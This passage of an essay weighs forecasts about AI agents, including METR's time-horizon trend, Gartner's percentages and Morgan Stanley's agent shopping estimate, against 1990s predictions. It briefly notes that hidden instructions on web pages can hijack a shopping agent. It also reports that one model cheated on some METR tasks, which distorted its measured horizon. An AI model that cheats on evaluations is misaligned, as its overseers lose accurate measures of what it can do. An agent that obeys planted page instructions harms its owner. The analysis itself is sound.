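Hermans asked how to stop outsiders from reading an agent or using it for their own gain, and a hidden instruction on a Web page can now let them do both. The forecast about hostile computers would have been wrong if it had concerned only programs that travel between computers, but Hermans's question was broader. Encrypting the agent, as proposed in the 1990s, would not help, because the agent has to understand the page in order to shop.

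## Today's forecasts about AI agents, checked for the same errors

Forecasts about agents became common again in 2024 and 2025, when language models started using browsers and writing software with little supervision. Laboratory heads, analysts and researchers predicted when agents would take over parts of people's work and shopping, and some of the dates they gave have already passed.

### The workforce of 2025

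Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output" of companies. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* dates the post to 6 January of that year. The word "may" made the forecast hard to prove wrong, but the first half came true at least in programming, where companies were paying for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex before the end of the year.

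The second half is undecided, partly because people are poor judges of their own output. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, let 16 experienced programmers use AI on some tasks in their own projects but not on others. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then.

Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* reported this as a much bolder forecast, that such AI would exist in 2025. Some 1990s forecasts that survive only in a journalist's paraphrase may be exaggerated in the same way.

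That month Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called agents "the new digital workforce" and predicted a multitrillion-dollar industry, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody can score this prediction without a date by which the industry should reach that size.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a more exact target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met this goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

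That verdict looks generous in light of later figures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's results from November. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes no success rate, so an agent that occasionally finishes a three-day task would qualify. The forecast was right by that definition, but is undecided if an intern has to be dependable. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028.

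### Gartner's percentages

The market research firm Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak risk controls. It also expected 33 per cent of business applications to include agents by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40 per cent would include them by 2026. The later forecast covered agents built for specific tasks, which may not be the same category, but Gartner was in effect predicting a similar share two years sooner.

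A forecast of "up to 40 per cent" would still be correct if the true figure were 6 per cent. Testing it properly would require a count of business applications and a definition of "agent" that does not depend on suppliers' labels. Gartner itself estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, and that many others had renamed their chatbots and automation tools. Three decades earlier, Nwana had found disk compressors being sold as agents.

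Gartner's forecast that 40 per cent of agent projects will be cancelled is not yet due. Even a count of the cancellations will be hard to interpret, because companies also abandon many ordinary software projects. If they abandon those at a similar rate, a 40 per cent cancellation rate will not be evidence about agents. Gartner polled 3,412 people who attended a webinar, and 19 per cent said their organisations had invested significantly in agents, while 42 per cent said they had invested cautiously. The poll measured how many had started projects and so can't show how many would abandon them. Gartner also has a commercial interest in predicting such failures, because it sells reports on how to avoid them.

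### METR's measure of task length

Some recent forecasts extend a measured trend, which few forecasters of the 1990s could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully 50 per cent of the time.

To find it, METR pays specialists to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

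probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80 per cent chance for a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance for an eight-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

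The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time over the whole period barely changed from 196 days. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

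*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) projects that the trend would reach tasks that take an expert a month sometime between 2027 and 2031. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings from a 40-hour week. Models would reach that length in mid-2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and in early 2028 if it is seven months. The forecast is on course, but only for the kind of task METR measures.

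Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, gave a range, which makes the forecast easier to score. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. Less than two months later, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). According to daily.dev, a site that summarises technology articles, Cotra then expected 100 hours by the end of the year. That is well above the top of the first range, which is one working week. METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

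### What the trend leaves out

Long horizons are hard to measure. *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier set took people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

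Two reanalyses suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

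A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble people's work, since they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular collection of real programming problems.

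Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on agents at work inside those companies. He uses the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. Extending the trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. When he compares like models with like, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. For the scenario *AI 2027*, in which agents complete tasks by 2027 that take people years, the gaps are more than 110 times.

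These ratios are approximate, because Naam estimated METR's hours from a general index of AI capability. Some tasks in a real company may also be impossible, or come with too little information, in which case no agent could succeed 80 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's 46 per cent is consistent with Naam's main point that, on real research, agents have even odds of success on tasks that take a few hours, not a working week.

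### Five conditions

A forecast that agents will do something for people usually depends on five conditions:

- Ability: the agent can do the task.
- Access: the other parties involved let it in.
- Loss: somebody bears the cost when it makes a mistake.
- Handover: owners let it make the decision.
- Gain: the firms involved do better with agents than without them.

Most forecasts cover only one or two of these explicitly.

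| Forecast | Due | Conditions it covers | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | Handover, gain | Held for programming; undecided on output |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Ability | Held on OpenAI's definition; undecided if it must be dependable |
| Gartner: up to 40% of business applications include agents | 2026 | None, since it counts what suppliers install | Undecided |
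| Cotra: agents can do 24-hour software tasks | End of 2026 | Ability | Held, but progress was faster than the central estimate |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Ability, loss, gain | Not yet due |
| METR's trend: agents can do month-long software tasks | 2027–2031 | Ability | Not yet due |
| Morgan Stanley: agents handle 10–20% of American online spending | 2030 | Handover | Not yet due |

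Gartner's forecast of cancellations covers the most conditions, perhaps because forecasters have to name a cause when they predict failure but not when they predict success.

### One shopping forecast, condition by condition

In late 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending by 2030, or 10 to 20 per cent of the total. It expected nearly half of online shoppers to use agents for about a quarter of their spending. Multiplying these shares gives about 12.5 per cent, which is within the range.

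The required growth doesn't rule out this forecast. Judging by Stripe's payments, agents' share was about one dollar in 2,000 in late November 2026. To reach one in ten, it would have to grow 200-fold, which over four years means doubling about every six months. That is much slower than the growth Forter recorded in 2026. But Morgan Stanley's calculation includes only how many people hand their shopping to agents and how much of it they hand over.

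| Condition | Position in late 2026 | In the multiplication? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models bought well in just over half of Visa's test attempts | Assumed |
| Access | Amazon blocks outside agents, while other large retailers admit them on their own terms | Left out |
| Loss | The owner usually pays for a poor choice within the agreed limit | Left out |
| Handover | About a quarter of Americans would trust AI with a payment | Yes |
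| Gain | Shops report larger orders from AI users; Amazon could lose advertising | Left out |

Whether retailers give agents access could make a large difference. By common estimates, Amazon takes about 40 per cent of American online retail spending. If it blocks outside agents until 2030, they will need to handle 17 to 33 per cent of online spending elsewhere to reach the forecast.

If each of the five conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. That figure is too low for shopping, because the conditions affect one another. An agent that chose better would win more trust and cause fewer losses. The conditions can also be partly met, and a market with half the shops open to agents might still be large. But a forecaster who estimates only one condition is in effect assuming that the other four will be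 met.

The firms' gains are uncertain too. Wahba cites a report by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's own shopping assistant supported $12 billion of extra sales in a year, about 2 per cent of its business. Walmart said that people who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 35 per cent more per order than the average customer. Neither figure shows that the assistant caused the spending, since people planning a big purchase may be more likely to ask for help. Both figures are also for retailers' own assistants. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts that agents accounted for only a small amount of sales but that it was important for the company to be "at the forefront". A retailer that fears missing out will prepare for agents whether or not they are profitable.

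The forecast could also come true easily if every purchase that began with a question to a shop's own assistant counted as agentic commerce. Access would no longer be a problem, and purchases involving Amazon's assistant would already put the total in the billions. On the strict reading, these purchases should not count, because the assistant works for the shop. The consultancy McKinsey forecast that agents would "orchestrate" up to $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030, several times Morgan Stanley's figure, but "orchestrate" could cover almost any sale in which AI played some part.

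### Why programmers delegated first

Programmers have handed over far more of their work than shoppers have. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming and AI tools. The survey found that 90 per cent of developers used coding agents every week and that AI had written 47 per cent of new code. Developers who answer a JetBrains survey may be keener on AI tools than most, but the contrast with one shopping dollar in 2,000 is too large for biased samples to explain.

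How much programmers gain is less clear. The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28 per cent noticed much less friction in their work than before AI, and engineering managers reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. The tools improved over that year, so the drop may partly reflect higher expectations or more careful estimates. The drop still shows that wide use is weak evidence of large savings.

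One explanation for the lead is that people delegate work sooner if a program can check it and nobody else has to consent. During training, an AI developer can automatically reward a model for every program that passes its tests, but a holiday plan or a choice of research topic is harder to grade. Later, the user can run tests before accepting an agent's changes and go back to the previous version if something breaks. The code usually belongs to the user's employer, so no outside company like Amazon can turn the agent away, and the employer bears any loss.

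METR's recent results fit this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) covers a wider set of tasks, some of which required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

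The rejected changes to public software projects support the point about consent. Agents had written code that passed the tests, but the projects' owners could still refuse it. Similarly, a third of the shops blocked BargainFinder in 1995, even though anyone could check the prices it found.

Other cases fit less well. Companies can test inference code automatically and need no outsider's permission to change it, yet OpenAI's agents failed most of the complex tasks. Firms let programs trade shares decades ago, even though nobody can check beforehand whether a trade is good and the exchange has to admit the program. Standard goods and very frequent decisions seem to have mattered more there. Programming also has other advantages, since models can learn from an enormous amount of public code and the programmers who build agents know what they want from them.

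It therefore helps if an agent's work is easy to check and doesn't need other people's consent, but these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. If the explanation is broadly right, companies will probably let agents reconcile company accounts well before letting them negotiate with suppliers.

### How accurate earlier technology forecasts were

Researchers have scored technology forecasts for half a century. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped little at best, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself.

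That last result matches what happened to the price forecast of the 1990s, when comparison sites arrived on time but prices did not converge. It is also a reason to treat METR's trend, which forecasts what agents can do, differently from Morgan Stanley's estimate, which forecasts how people and shops will respond.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight experts judged about 45 of the forecasts accurate. The share was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, far higher than in any other field.

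Many of the computing forecasts were broad, which limits how much encouragement their success offers for forecasts about agents. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, lists "pervasive business use of computers" among the best rated. It specifies no mechanism, so it could hardly be wrong about how the change would happen. Muehlhauser also found signs of great overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, about twice the share that came true. He acknowledged that they may have meant something weaker, and that no survey from the time shows how surprising the forecasts were.

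Some long-range forecasts do well. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. But armies are unusual customers, because a defence ministry can decide to buy a technology and order its soldiers to use it, which settles both access and handover.

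Shannon Fye, Steven Charbonneau, Jason Hay and Carie Mullins (2013) compared nine features of technology forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Janca's 1995 panel fits this pattern, because it correctly predicted that people would use software to find products but was off by about 25 years on the date. METR's trend is therefore probably a better guide to timing than a consultancy's estimate. An estimate built on assumptions about shoppers is not quantitative in the same sense, because there is hardly any past agent shopping to measure.

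### Were 1990s agents simply too weak?

Language models can handle pages and requests that the agents of the 1990s could not, so it may be a mistake to draw lessons about today's agents from Telescript or Kasbah. On this view, the old forecasts failed only because the earlier agents lacked this ability.

This is largely right for Maes's assistants, FIPA's common language and Kasbah's matching of second-hand goods, which ran into obstacles that language models have since removed. The 25 years that the earlier assistants took is therefore the wrong evidence for how long today's will take. Forecasters in the 1990s also had no measurements like METR's of how fast ability was growing.

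Other failures had little to do with ability and came instead from what sellers wanted. BargainFinder and Telescript both worked as their makers intended, but some shops blocked BargainFinder and hardly any installed Telescript.

More capable agents can still get around some of these obstacles. Telescript needed shops to install software, but an agent that can fill in an ordinary checkout page doesn't. However, large sellers also have more reason to resist a more capable agent. BargainFinder only exposed a CD shop's prices, whereas Muse can complete a purchase and skip the pages where Amazon sells advertising.

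The reply is also limited because it rests on a handful of cases, and some of the obstacles overlapped. Kasbah's second trial had too few matching buyers and sellers, for example, but an agent that could interpret descriptions and suggest a substitute might have found more matches. The old record is therefore poor evidence about METR's forecast of month-long software tasks, but much better evidence about Morgan Stanley's forecast, which leaves out the sellers' response, a factor Hermans also dismissed in 1996.
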